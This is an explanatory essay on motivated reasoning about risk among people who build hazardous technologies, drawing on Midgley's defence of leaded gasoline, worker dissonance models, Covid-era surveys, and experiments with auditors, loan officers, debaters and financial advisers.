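# Motivated reasoning about risk among people who build dangerous technologies

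## What motivated reasoning about risk is and how it can be detected

Motivated reasoning occurs when a person's wish to reach a conclusion affects how they seek, remember or weigh evidence. Psychologists have studied it mostly in politics and in people's views of themselves, but it also matters for hazardous technologies. Insiders, meaning people who build, run, finance or study such a technology for a living, often know its dangers best and gain most from believing they are small. Chemical manufacture, spaceflight, mortgage lending, work with dangerous pathogens and the development of artificial intelligence (AI) all depend on insiders' judgement of risk. When an insider calls a hazard small, everyone else needs a way to tell whether that estimate comes from knowledge.

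### An engineer and leaded gasoline

In 1923 General Motors began selling gasoline with a small dose of tetraethyl lead, which stops engines from knocking. The engineer Thomas Midgley had led the research. In October 1924 at least five workers went violently insane and died at a plant in Bayway, New Jersey, that made the concentrated compound. In May 1925, twelve days before a federal hearing on the fuel, Midgley gave a newspaper interview.

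In The World's *Says Best Proof of Ethyl Gas Lies in Record of Use* (1925), Midgley argued that ethyl gas was safe because perhaps 300 million gallons had been sold through 20,000 stations in two years without affecting one garage worker. A doctor had followed forty men at the company's Dayton plant and found nothing wrong. When the reporter asked whether it was dangerous to get the compound on one's hands, Midgley sent for some pure tetraethyl lead, washed his hands in it, and said he would run no risk by doing that every day. He said exhaust posed no danger to the public, but also that the company had not tested exhaust in the streets.

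He was wrong about the risk to the public. The review *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* describes leaded gasoline as a global health catastrophe, with lower intelligence in millions of children and early deaths among millions of adults. But his error doesn't show why he said what he did, and at least five explanations fit the interview.

He may have known more than his critics. He had worked on the compound since its discovery in 1921 and had sales and medical records that they lacked.

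Insiders may have differed from outsiders because of who joined, stayed or left, which is called a selection effect. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, turned down an offer to study the compound for General Motors because he wanted more freedom than the company would give him (Kovarik 2005, *Ethyl*). If worried people decline such offers and unworried people accept, insiders will be less worried than outsiders even though nobody has changed their mind.

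Midgley may instead have deceived himself. Self-deception here means sincerely holding a belief that one's interests helped to produce, and his interests were large. Kovarik (1994), in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, quotes a March 1923 note in which Midgley expected to capture at least a fifth of American gasoline sales at three cents gross a gallon, which Kovarik puts at $60 million a year.

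Midgley may also have absorbed his view from colleagues, since mild poisoning starts to look normal when several people have it. In December 1922, during a winter when he and three other laboratory employees had lead poisoning, he warned a chemist at Cornell that the men there might get a slight case of painter's colic, the stomach pains that lead causes. He said this was "nothing to worry about as several of our boys have it."

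The last candidate is strategic speech, which means saying something about a risk for its effect on others, whatever one believes. Midgley certainly did this on the related question of whether lead had substitutes. In April 1925 he told the American Chemical Society that tetraethyl lead was the only material available that could do the job, yet he had confidentially advised Navy fliers to use a blend of gasoline, benzol and alcohol instead because the lead still caused engine trouble. On the health hazard, the evidence suggests he was sincere, since his letters were as dismissive as his interview. This evidence is only moderate because the letters Kovarik quotes went to a contractor and an oil-industry engineer, both of whom Midgley had reason to reassure.

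### What the term covers

Most later work starts from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990). Kunda defined motivation broadly, as any wish, desire or preference about the outcome of a reasoning task, and distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer.

According to Kunda, people who reason toward a conclusion they want still try to be rational. They search memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion, and use these to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They don't notice that the search was one-sided, or that they would have found different facts if they had wanted a different conclusion. Because they need a persuasive case, they come to believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits." In one experiment that Kunda reviews, the experimenters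 led students, most of them extraverts, to think that introversion helps academic success. These students then gave themselves lower ratings for extraversion than other students gave themselves, but still rated themselves as extraverts.

Midgley's interview fits this limit rather well. After Bayway, he could not credibly argue that concentrated lead vapour was harmless, and he didn't try; he conceded the deaths and blamed them on ignorance of the compound's effects. He could still argue that the diluted fuel was harmless, because nobody had complained and slow poisoning is easy to miss. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) likewise concludes that the bias seems most common where information is ambiguous. It is less clear whether expertise protects against it. Some studies in the review link better scientific reasoning to less bias, while others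 find that people use the skill to rationalize what they already think. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan cites research in which expert scientists were at least sometimes prone to it.

Motivated reasoning differs from ordinary optimism, as *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (Thaler, 2020) showed with more than 1,500 subjects. Subjects answered factual questions, such as what share of children with a certain leukemia survive five years, by giving the figure they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. A message then told them that the true answer was higher or lower, and they judged whether it came from a source that was always right or one that was always wrong. Since they had put even odds on "higher" and "lower", the direction of the message carried no clue about its source, and an unbiased reasoner would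 trust good and bad news equally. Subjects did so when the news was good or bad for other people, rating good news 0.2 percentage points less likely to be true than bad news, a difference indistinguishable from zero. But they rated news 5.3 points more likely to be true when it favoured their political party, and 8.5 points more likely when it told them they had performed better than expected. An insider's estimate of whether their own work harms people looks much more like the questions about party and performance than the one about leukemia.

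Confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, is harder to separate from motivated reasoning, because insiders usually both believe and hope that their technology is safe. Hutmacher and colleagues discuss this as the "observational equivalence problem". Kunda partly overcame it in a 1987 study by showing that doubt varied with personal stake. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than other women by an article saying that caffeine endangered women. Men, who presumably held the same prior beliefs, showed no such gap, and the women showed it only when the article described the risk as serious. Thaler's design in *The Fake News Effect* (2020) also avoids the problem, because its messages contain no information that people could interpret in light of their prior beliefs. The two biases may still share a mechanism. Kunda suggests that a wish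 may only lead people to ask "is my desired conclusion true?", and that their normal tendency to look for confirming instances then produces the bias.

Lying differs from both, because a liar knows the less welcome estimate and keeps it back.

### Five ways to tell the explanations apart

An experimenter can assign a stake at random, so that people with and without it do not differ in knowledge, character or colleagues. In *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, Qiao (2026) had participants watch a ball drawn from one of two urns and judge which urn it was, given two conflicting accounts of what the urns contained. Everyone did the task twice, in random order, once with equal pay for either urn and once with higher pay if it turned out to be urn X. The higher pay raised the reported probability of X by 1.7 percentage points on average. Most of the effect came from the roughly 17% of participants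 who picked whichever account best fitted the ball and ignored the other; their estimates rose by 8.4 points. Among the more than 60% who averaged the two accounts, estimates rose by 0.5 points. Of the earlier experiments Qiao reviews, one found that random stakes shift beliefs and another found no significant shift. Money alone seems to move beliefs a little in some people. A career is a very different stake from a payment in an urn task, and its effect could be larger or smaller.

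Another source of evidence is revealed belief, which is belief inferred from what people do with their own money or safety. Stockton Rush, chief executive of the submersible company OceanGate, was one of five people who died in June 2023 when its vessel Titan imploded on a dive to the Titanic. People had repeatedly warned Rush about the danger, according to the summary of the US Coast Guard's final report in *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight* (Deliso, 2025). *OceanGate's Titan sub implosion was preventable* (Bahgat, 2025) reports that the investigators also found the design and safety procedures inadequate. Rush's presence aboard is strong evidence that he did not privately expect the vessel to fail, though it is not evidence that the vessel was sound. Midgley's hand-washing is much weaker evidence of what he believed, because it was brief, he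 did it for a reporter, and he said in the same interview that the company fired any worker who spilled the compound on himself.

Timing can help detect motivated reasoning where nobody can run an experiment. If a person's estimate of a technology's risk drops when they acquire shares in the company developing it, and rises again when they sell, new knowledge is unlikely to explain the changes. In Midgley's case, the dates are weak evidence. He wrote his dismissive letter to Cornell three months before the note about profits, but by then he had spent a year on his own discovery and was about to receive a medal for it. His opinion of lead compounds before December 1921 would be more useful evidence.

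Another way to detect motivated reasoning is to ask equally expert people who have no stake in the technology. Engineers from the chemical company DuPont visited Bayway in September 1924, weeks before the deaths there. LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead* describes them as "greatly shocked" by the equipment and the methods. Standard Oil, which ran the plant, dismissed their warnings, and DuPont's technical director refused to adopt Standard's process. The DuPont engineers were the closest available match in expertise, but their employer had a stake too. It also made the compound, owned about a third of General Motors, and had lost some of the manufacturing to Standard. The critics with no money in lead were mostly physicians and physiologists. Henderson, whose speech of April 1925 appears in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, predicted that poisoning would develop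 so insidiously that leaded fuel would be almost everywhere before the public noticed. He was right, but he differed from Midgley in training as well as in interest, so it is hard to tell which difference explains their disagreement.

Finally, one can pay people to be accurate, or make them expect to justify their answers. Kunda reviews experiments in which this reduced several biases, including reliance on first impressions and on ethnic stereotypes, but did not remove all of them. In Philip Tetlock's studies, the prospect of having to justify a judgement helped only if subjects knew of it before they saw the evidence. A bonus offered at the end should therefore lead a liar to tell the truth, provided the answer stays private, but leave much of a sincere bias in place. Payment also requires an outcome that someone can check within a reasonable time, and a bet made in 1925 on the health effects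 of exhaust would have taken decades to pay out.

The predictions for an insider who gives a low estimate are roughly these:

| Explanation | Stake assigned at random | Own money or safety | Timing | Equally expert outsiders | Payment for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better knowledge | No change | Conduct matches words | Estimate moves with new evidence | Agree once they see the same data | No change |
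| Selection | No change | Conduct matches words | Estimate already low before joining | See more risk | Little change |
| Self-deception | Estimate falls | Conduct mostly matches words | Estimate falls when the stake appears | See more risk | Partial correction, mainly if promised early |
| Absorbed from colleagues | No change while colleagues stay the same | Conduct matches words | Estimate falls after joining, whatever the pay | See more risk if they work in other circles | Little change |
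| Strategic speech | Public statement changes, private estimate does not | Conduct contradicts words | Statement shifts with stake and audience | See more risk than the insider admits | Private answer rises |

No single test distinguishes all five explanations. People's conduct separates strategic speech from the other four, but does little to separate those four from each other. Random assignment can expose self-deception, but it doesn't show how relaxed people were about risk before they took the job. Self-deception and absorbed belief are the hardest pair to separate, because a new job brings the salary and the colleagues on the same day. Separating them would require people whose pay changed while their colleagues did not, or the reverse. Several explanations can also be true of the same person.

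Better knowledge explains Midgley's case poorly. The companies' own medical committee issued a report in August 1924 that Kovarik describes as highly cautionary, and Midgley admitted he had no data from the streets. Strategic speech explains what he said about alternatives. The record on the hazard itself fits self-deception and shared habit about equally well.

### Why a motive does not refute a belief

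If Midgley's interests shaped his view of leaded gasoline, his word was poor evidence of whether it was safe, but his bias would not show that it was dangerous. An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose an insider would call a product safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 90% of the time if it were not. A listener who starts out 50% confident that the product is safe should move to only about 51% after hearing the insider call it safe. If the insider would call a dangerous product safe only 20% of the time, the same statement should move the listener to about 83%. The motive removes nearly all the value of the reassurance, but the listener would need evidence about the product itself to drop below 50%.

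Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial poisoning, criticized a study's funding separately from its method. The US Bureau of Mines had tested the exhaust from leaded gasoline on animals under a contract with General Motors, and reported in October 1924 that the danger to the public was "seemingly remote." Hamilton wrote to the Surgeon General that labor would always doubt a negative result because of the company's funding. The funding was a good reason to look for flaws in the tests, and Hamilton identified one: the bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up.

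Critics have interests as well, and insiders are quick to mention them. While recovering from lead poisoning in Miami, Midgley wrote that legislation might come, "fostered by competition and fanatical health cranks." A hostile reader might also say that Hamilton's career gave her an interest in finding more lead poisoning, since she had built her reputation on a study of occupational disease in Illinois that turned up over 500 cases of it. People on both sides of the dispute over AI make the same kind of charge. Because it fits anyone with a job and a reputation, it can't be used to show which side is right. Kahan remarks that research on motivated reasoning ought to be humbling, unless people see the bias only in those who disagree with them.

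Extra suspicion of unwelcome evidence can be reasonable. Hutmacher and colleagues describe the argument that someone with good grounds for a belief may reasonably expect a contrary study to contain a mistake, and look harder for one. This defence holds only if the person acquired those grounds honestly. An engineer with years of sound measurements could use it, but Midgley's grounds were only a sales record and forty men in Dayton. Two weeks after his interview, The World published the first details of tests at Columbia University, in which animals exposed to the diluted fuel had absorbed lead and all two dozen rats in a vapour chamber had died.

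## Workers who come to believe a dangerous job is safe

One winter, when Thomas Midgley had lead poisoning himself, he told a chemist not to worry about it, though he stood to lose his own health if he was wrong. In 1982 the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens described how personal danger can make people less honest about a hazard. In their model, workers play down a danger because it frightens them, and then fail to protect themselves from it.

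### A worker who refuses equipment worth buying

*The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance*, by Akerlof and Dickens, starts from three assumptions. Fear is unpleasant, so people have preferences about what they believe as well as what happens to them. They have some choice over their beliefs, partly because they can choose which information to look for. And once they choose a belief, it tends to last.

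The workers first decide whether to take a job in a hazardous industry, when no safety equipment is available to buy. At this point they see the risk accurately. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) point out in *Optimal Expectations* that the workers even foresee that they will distort their beliefs later. Once in the job, they settle on a belief about how dangerous it is. When safety equipment comes on the market, they use that belief to decide whether to buy it.

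Suppose the chance of an accident is 10%, an accident costs the worker 1,000, and equipment that prevents it costs 60. Going without the equipment costs 100 on average, so buying it saves 40. A worker who believes the true figure buys the equipment, but one who has come to believe the risk is zero sees no reason to, and loses 40 on average as a result. That belief also spared the worker the dread of doing the job unprotected before the equipment was available. If that relief is worth more than 40, the worker comes out ahead.

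This comparison allows only two beliefs, the truth and zero. A worker who can shade the estimate has another option, because the equipment still looks worth buying at any believed chance above 6%. If dread rises in proportion to the believed chance, the total costs look like this (leaving out accidents before the equipment arrives, which are equally likely whatever the worker believes):

| Believed chance | Buys equipment? | Total cost if full dread is 50 | Total cost if full dread is 100 |
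|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (true) | Yes | 50 + 60 = 110 | 100 + 60 = 160 |
| Just over 6% | Yes | 30 + 60 = 90 | 60 + 60 = 120 |
| Zero | No | 0 + 100 = 100 | 0 + 100 = 100 |

A mildly frightened worker does best by believing the risk is slightly lower than it is and still buying protection. Once full dread exceeds about 67, the worker does better by denying the risk completely, because the dread that remains at a 6% belief is then greater than the 40 lost through denial. So the workers who refuse protection should be the ones whom the danger would otherwise frighten most.

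A law requiring everyone to use the equipment would help the worker in the last column, who could stay calm and pay 60 instead of 100. Akerlof and Dickens used this to argue for safety regulation even where workers understood the risk when they took the job.

Their evidence from real workplaces was thinner. They reported that well-educated employees who worked with hazardous chemicals significantly underestimated the risk. *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking* (2023) cites this as an example of people changing their beliefs to fit their actions. A volume from the US National Academies cites them for a related idea, that people prefer not to acknowledge dangers they believe they cannot avoid. But the chemical workers may have underestimated the risk because they didn't know how large it was.

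There is also evidence that workers know roughly which jobs are dangerous. Econlib, an economics reference site, describes a survey of 496 workers. In industries with five or fewer disabling injuries per million hours worked, 24% of workers called their job dangerous, while in the most hazardous industries all of the workers did. Viscusi and O'Connor's *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* (1984) describes workers as taking jobs whose risks they don't fully understand, learning from experience, and quitting if the pay doesn't make up for the risks they discover.

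This counts strongly against the idea that complete denial is common in dangerous trades. It counts less against the idea that workers shade the risk, because a worker who put a 10% risk at 6% would still call the job dangerous. Workers who perceived a risk were also paid more for it, but that doesn't favour either side, because the workers in Akerlof and Dickens's model see the risk clearly when they choose the job and would also demand higher pay.

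### How far a belief should bend

Brunnermeier and Parker built a more general theory, in which people hold the beliefs that best balance the pleasure of looking forward to good outcomes against the harm of acting on false expectations. They found that a little optimism usually makes people better off. A slightly wrong belief changes a decision only slightly, and if the decision was already close to the best one, that change does very little harm. Roughly, when a belief is off by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the pleasure grows with $\varepsilon$ but the harm grows only with $\varepsilon^2$.

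The distortion should be larger when mistakes do the believer little harm and the comforting belief brings a lot of happiness. Brunnermeier and Parker mention weather forecasters and people who set published gambling odds as professionals who predict very accurately. They treat the process as unconscious, so people can't work out the truth by correcting for their own bias. They also rule out belief in the impossible, so people in their model can overestimate their chance of winning a lottery only if they hold a ticket.

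On this theory, an engineer whose risk estimate affects no decision about their own safety has little reason to keep it accurate. They have even less reason when the harm would fall on other people, though the engineer may then also feel less dread and so have less need for optimism.

### Going back to work in May 2020

The best field test comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. In *Motivated Optimism and Workplace Risk*, Orhun, Cohn and Raymond (2024) surveyed American workers who were at home but would have to return to their workplaces on a date someone else had set. If dread causes denial, workers should deny the risk more as the date gets closer.

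The survey ran in four waves between 6 and 25 May 2020. To qualify, people had to have worked outside the home before the pandemic, be on furlough or working from home at the time of the survey, and have to return to their workplace with no say over when. Of the 3,904 people who qualified, Orhun and colleagues dropped 21 who had already tested positive and six with invalid postcodes.

Workers due to return soon gave lower estimates of the extra infection risk from going back than workers with longer to wait, and expected to be less ill if they caught the virus. They were also more pessimistic about the risk of infection at home. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Workers returning to the office become more optimistic about COVID-19 safety* (2022) quotes Orhun as saying that people staying at home were glad not to be at work, while those about to return thought that work was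 "not so bad after all" and that home was probably less safe than they had believed.

The result for home matters because the return dates, though outside the workers' control, weren't random. Employers in places with little Covid may have reopened earlier, and their staff would then have been right to worry less, but about home as well as work. New screens and masks at work could justify a lower estimate of the risk there, but not a higher estimate of the risk at home. Explaining both shifts without motivated reasoning would require two separate changes that happened to coincide with the return date.

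The shift was larger among people aged 60 or over and people with medical conditions that put them at higher risk from the virus. It did not vary with gender, education, income, political beliefs or general aversion to risk. Brunnermeier and Parker's theory allows for either a larger or a smaller shift among vulnerable people, who had the most dread to relieve but also the most to lose from carelessness. Relief may have mattered more partly because they had to go back whatever they believed, so an accurate estimate of the risk could help them take better precautions but not let them stay home.

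Because these workers had no choice, it is also hard to argue that they were justifying a decision of their own, and Orhun and colleagues designed the study partly to set that explanation aside. But they measured beliefs, so separate evidence is needed to show that workers refuse worthwhile protection, which is the harmful step in Akerlof and Dickens's model.

### Shocks, losses and pay for accuracy

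Unlike the pandemic, an experiment can assign the threat at random. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments that did this, with 1,714 people.

In the first, 60 people in Amsterdam saw a striped patch for 150 milliseconds and said whether it tilted left or right. They knew beforehand which tilt carried a one-in-three chance of an electric shock to the wrist within eight seconds. They had rated the strength of the shock 7 to 9 out of 10 for pain. Their answers had no effect on the shock, and accuracy could win them money. They still identified the safe patches correctly 72.3% of the time and the threatening ones 68.6% of the time. Because the threatening tilt switched between left and right, a habit of answering "left" could not have caused the gap.

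The later experiments took place online and replaced the shock with a loss of money:

| Participants | Task | Threat | Accuracy on safe patterns minus accuracy on threatening ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Tilt of one patch | Electric shock | 4.1 points |
| 221 | Tilt of one patch | Loss of money | 16.6 points |
| 426 | Overall tilt of eight patches | Loss of money | 4.3 points |
| 407 | Majority colour among 100 dots | Loss of money | 8.5 points |

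The average gap was 8.3 points. Engelmann and colleagues warn against applying these effect sizes to other settings, and judging a tilt in a fraction of a second is very different from judging a job over several years. They also suggest that the shock experiment may have produced a small gap because of a selection effect, in which a recruitment message that mentioned shocks attracted people who minded them less.

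They had taken their predictions from a model much like Brunnermeier and Parker's, in which the gap $W$ is

$$W = \frac{2\sigma q Z}{M + 2\lambda}$$

Here $\sigma$ is how strongly a person feels dread, $q$ is the chance of the shock once the threatening pattern has appeared, and $Z$ is how bad the shock is. $M$ is the prize for accuracy, and $\lambda$ is how hard it is to bend the belief, and it is higher when the evidence is clear. The gap should therefore shrink when the patterns are easier or the prize is larger, and grow when the threat is worse.

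Only the prediction about clarity held in all four experiments. The gap was larger for harder patterns, and in the shock experiment it was statistically significant only for the hardest ones, at about 8 points. Raising a possible loss from 10 pence to £5 made people more anxious but did not significantly widen the gap. Raising the prize for accuracy up to 200-fold made people answer more slowly and report concentrating harder, but in the first three experiments it had no effect on the bias. In the second experiment, the gap was 16.6 points with a prize of 10 pence and 17.0 points with a prize of £8.

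Pay did help some people in the dot task, where they had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots. The larger prize reduced the gap among the 38% who said they sometimes counted. The 9% who always counted got 88% of their answers right and showed no significant gap. Engelmann and colleagues conclude that people don't weigh the costs and benefits of fooling themselves. Wishful thinking seems closer to an automatic process limited by the evidence, much as Kunda described.

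This makes paying people for accuracy a weaker test for self-deception. Even when people know about a bonus from the start, it may leave a sincere bias unchanged unless it also leads them to measure something. An insider with no data to collect is more like the people judging a tilted patch than the people counting dots.

In the fifth experiment, 300 people stood to lose 50 pence each time one pattern appeared and another 300 stood to gain 50 pence, with the same expected earnings. The first group was about 14 points more accurate on patterns that brought no loss, and the second was about 5 points more accurate on patterns that brought no gain. The threat of a loss therefore biased people towards comforting beliefs in this experiment, but the prospect of a gain did not, which fits Thaler's finding that good news alone is not enough to cause this bias. In a further survey of 470 people, Thaler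 found a sizeable gap between the beliefs that make people happier and the beliefs they reason their way towards. Fear of harm may therefore be more likely than hope of a bonus to lead people to deny a risk, at least when they would suffer the harm themselves.

People also differed in how much they did this. A person's bias in one half of the trials correlated at about 0.5 with their bias in the other half. If more fearful workers leave a dangerous trade, it could therefore end up with an unusual number of people who are good at not being afraid.

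### Nuclear workers at La Hague

The plant at La Hague, on the Normandy coast, reprocesses spent nuclear fuel. In the 1980s the ethnologist Françoise Zonabend studied how its workers and neighbours lived with the risk. Her study appeared in English as *The Nuclear Peninsula* (Zonabend, 1993). Workers described their tasks with euphemisms borrowed from women's housework, such as cleaning. According to the publisher of a later French edition, Zonabend describes how people ignored, denied and "symbolically manipulated" the threat.

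This may not be an example of Akerlof and Dickens's model. Marie Ghis Malfilatre (2019), in *De l'expérience ouvrière des risques au problème public des déchets nucléaires*, describes Zonabend's subjects as using countless rhetorical defences that let them work there despite risks they knew about. A man who calls decontamination "cleaning" may believe that it is as safe as cleaning, in which case he underestimates the risk. But he may also know that it isn't, and prefer not to think about the danger while he works.

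Interviews are good at showing how people talk about a danger and which subjects they avoid, but rarely show how they would estimate the risk numerically or what they thought of it before taking the job. Workers may also choose their words for an interviewer, particularly in a district that depends on the plant, and those who found the fear unbearable may have left before the interviews began.

Ten years before Zonabend's research, some workers at the same plant had spoken out about their working conditions. Ghis Malfilatre found that the average yearly radiation dose per employee rose by 40% between 1967 and 1970, to the highest level at any site of France's Atomic Energy Commission. Management encouraged staff to repair equipment before it had been decontaminated, to shorten stoppages. Management considered the situation satisfactory, but in January 1971 the plant's largest union, with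 about 300 members, told workers in capital letters to look after their health in spite of the management. In 1976 workers secretly made a film with outside film-makers about their working conditions and nuclear waste, *Condamnés à réussir* ("Condemned to Succeed"), and showed it in public.

These workers faced a similar hazard and documented it. They also had a strong union and some hope of changing things. This fits the idea that the dangers people ignore are mainly those they can't escape, but one plant in two decades is a weak test. When Ghis Malfilatre interviewed former employees many years later, they remembered the early 1970s as a golden age, though they qualified this when discussing the plant's practical problems. The medical service recorded 453 admissions to the decontamination unit in 1974, up from 280 the year before, with no increase in staff.

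## Experiments on pay, interest and professional judgement

The workers at La Hague were exposed to the radiation themselves. When a loan officer approves a bad loan or an auditor passes bad accounts, the harm falls mostly on other people, so fear gives the officer or auditor little reason to deny the risk, but pay and loyalty might. Employers don't assign jobs at random, but experimenters can randomly assign bonuses or the side a person takes, and some have done so with working professionals.

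### Loan officers and auditors

In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (2015), Cole, Kanz and Klapper tested how pay affects the way commercial bank loan officers in India assess risk. Some officers earned a bonus for the loans they originated, while others earned money according to how the loans performed. The officers also rated each loan's risk, giving safer loans higher scores. The research network J-PAL reports that officers on origination bonuses gave ratings 0.16 standard deviations higher on average than officers paid for loan performance. A shift of that size would move a median loan to about the 56th percentile for safety.

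J-PAL interprets this as a change in how the officers perceived risk. That may be right, but an officer who approves a doubtful loan to earn the bonus also has a reason to rate it highly, so that the approval looks sensible. The random assignment shows that the bonus caused the higher ratings, but not whether the officers believed them.

Pay could also improve loan officers' judgement. Strong rewards for performance led them to screen applications more carefully and make more profitable loans. This benefit shrank when the reward came later or when officers were protected from losses. Both conditions are common in hazardous industries, where the harm may appear years after the bonus and cost far more than any employee could repay.

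Auditors are supposed to resist their clients' wishes. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms five hypothetical cases that the accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those hired by the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. Neither age nor years of experience made a difference.

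The auditors had nothing to gain from either answer, and they had reasons to be careful. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice. Whether accounts comply with the rules shouldn't depend on who is asking, though some auditors may have assumed that an investor would want a stricter reading. The company's auditors also put somewhat more favourable values on the disputed items, but that difference was not statistically significant.

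### Taking a side without a financial stake

Moore and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out whether people believe their own biased assessments. The participants were 112 members of the public, mostly in their twenties, who worked in groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each of them. Everyone received the same information about a company called E-Settle. The agents first advised their clients openly, then gave the experimenters a private valuation that they had been asked to make as impartial as possible. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and agents earned an extra $3 if their private valuation was within $3 million of that figure.

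The sellers' agents privately valued E-Settle at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. An agent who had only been slanting the valuation for the client could have stopped at this point and had a better chance of the $3. The agents had seen their clients' valuations, which may have raised or lowered their estimates, but the gap remained after Moore and colleagues allowed for this.

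Some agents received a flat $9, some shared in their client's gains, and some depended on the client to reward them with future business. These arrangements made no significant difference to the private valuations. Even agents on the flat fee favoured their clients, although they gained nothing by it, so taking a side was enough to bias people. The experiment is much weaker evidence that pay adds no further bias. There were only 56 agents across six combinations of role and pay, about nine in each, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

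The agents knew that their role had affected their valuations, but they underestimated the effect. Buyers' agents thought on average that it had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the professors' figure. In another experiment, where every agent received a flat fee, 57% bet that their private valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, and only 25% were right. Asking insiders to correct for their own bias is therefore unlikely to remove much of it.

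### Debaters who persuade themselves

Competitive debating routinely assigns people to sides at random. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. After learning the topic and their side, debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and could not do any research. They then estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true. In a debate on free movement within the European Union, for example, one statement was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country.

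At the start of the tournament, before they knew the topics, debaters who would later support or oppose the motions held the same beliefs on average. After the 15 minutes, each side was more inclined to believe the facts that helped its case, with a gap of 7 percentage points between them. The two sides also differed by 6 points in how likely they thought supporters were to win most of the debates in other rooms, where their own skill could make no difference. The researchers found no clear effect on how the debaters divided money between charities. After an hour of debate, in which everyone heard the opposing arguments, the gaps were about 5 points on the facts and 8 points on the other rooms.

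Each answer could win the debater a prize, with a probability of

$$w = 1-(R-r)^2$$

where $r$ is the probability the debater reported and $R$ is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. A debater whose honest belief is $p$ does best by reporting $p$, and reporting $r$ instead lowers the expected chance of winning by $(r-p)^2$.

Schwardmann and colleagues found that raising the prize from €5 to €50 had no detectable effect on the bias about facts. But the formula penalises small errors very little. If each side shifted by half of the 7-point gap, a debater's belief was off by 3.5 points. That error costs $0.035^2$, or about 0.12%, of the prize, which is roughly half a cent when the prize is €5 and 6 cents when it is €50. The expected cost was lower still, because the researchers paid out on only two randomly chosen answers. The same arithmetic led Brunnermeier and Parker to expect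 a little optimism from almost everyone. The tenfold increase was therefore a weak test of what a serious penalty for error would do.

### How an incentive enters a judgement

People judge a case with more bias towards their own side if they learn which side they are on before reading the evidence. In a 1993 experiment by George Loewenstein and colleagues, 160 people argued for either the plaintiff or the defendant in a mock lawsuit. The plaintiff's side predicted that the judge would award about $14,500 more than the defendant's side predicted, and thought a fair settlement was about $17,700 higher. In 1995, Linda Babcock and colleagues ran a follow-up with 94 people, telling some which side they were on before they read the case and others only afterwards. The gap between the two sides' predictions was about $25,500 wider among those told beforehand, according to figures that Schwardmann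 and colleagues compiled. Both groups read the same documents and went on to negotiate, so the extra bias must have entered while they were reading. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), Babcock and Loewenstein therefore attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information. A replication in 2019 found effects about half as large.

Uri Gneezy and co-authors found something similar with commissions in *Bribing the Self* (2020). Advisers were more biased if they learned which product paid a commission before they evaluated the products. In the version that Schwardmann and colleagues list, with 900 people online, the timing changed the share of advisers who believed the client would prefer the commission-paying product by 34 percentage points. The advisers earned nothing for answering this question accurately, so some may have been making excuses. An engineer usually knows who is paying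 before the test results arrive, which is the order that led to more bias among the advisers.

A person who knows the desired answer also looks for arguments in a one-sided way. The debaters received no new evidence in their 15 minutes, so any change in their views came from their own thinking. Schwardmann and colleagues attribute part of the shift to debaters thinking of more arguments for their own side and then not correcting for this. Someone looking for reasons why a valve is safe might think of six, and two reasons why it isn't. They can then mistake that count for the balance of the evidence, when it reflects how they spent their time.

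Unclear evidence leaves more room for motivated reasoning, as Engelmann and colleagues found with their striped patches. Moore and colleagues chose cases without a clear answer for the same reason. Even in these cases, auditors working for the company rejected its accounting 71% of the time, so their role changed some verdicts but not most.

A judgement can shift even when none of the facts are in doubt. In *Removing Commissions Does not Restore Impartial Advice*, Chen and Gesche (2016) had advisers who knew all the odds and payoffs recommend one of three gambles to a client who didn't know the odds. One gamble was so risky that only someone who enjoyed risk should have wanted it. More than half of the advisers recommended it when they were offered a small bonus for doing so, while almost none did without the bonus.

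The advisers then chose a gamble for themselves, with no bonus. Slightly under 10% of those who had never been offered a bonus picked the risky gamble, and those who had been offered a bonus earlier were almost three times as likely to pick it. When the advisers later advised a second client, again without a bonus, 30% of the bonus group still recommended the risky gamble, compared with almost none of the other group.

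The advisers risked their own earnings, so their choices are evidence of what they believed, and they count against the idea that everyone in the bonus group knowingly gave bad advice. Chen and Gesche think that people dislike seeing themselves as corruptible. Changing their recommendation once the bonus had gone would have meant admitting that they had given the first one for money, so the advisers came to see the gamble as a good one. They may also have remembered the reasons they had found for it the first time. Either way, they had the odds in front of them, so the change was in how much risk they found acceptable, not in their opinion of the odds. An engineer could likewise come to accept more risk while still estimating accurately how often a part will fail.

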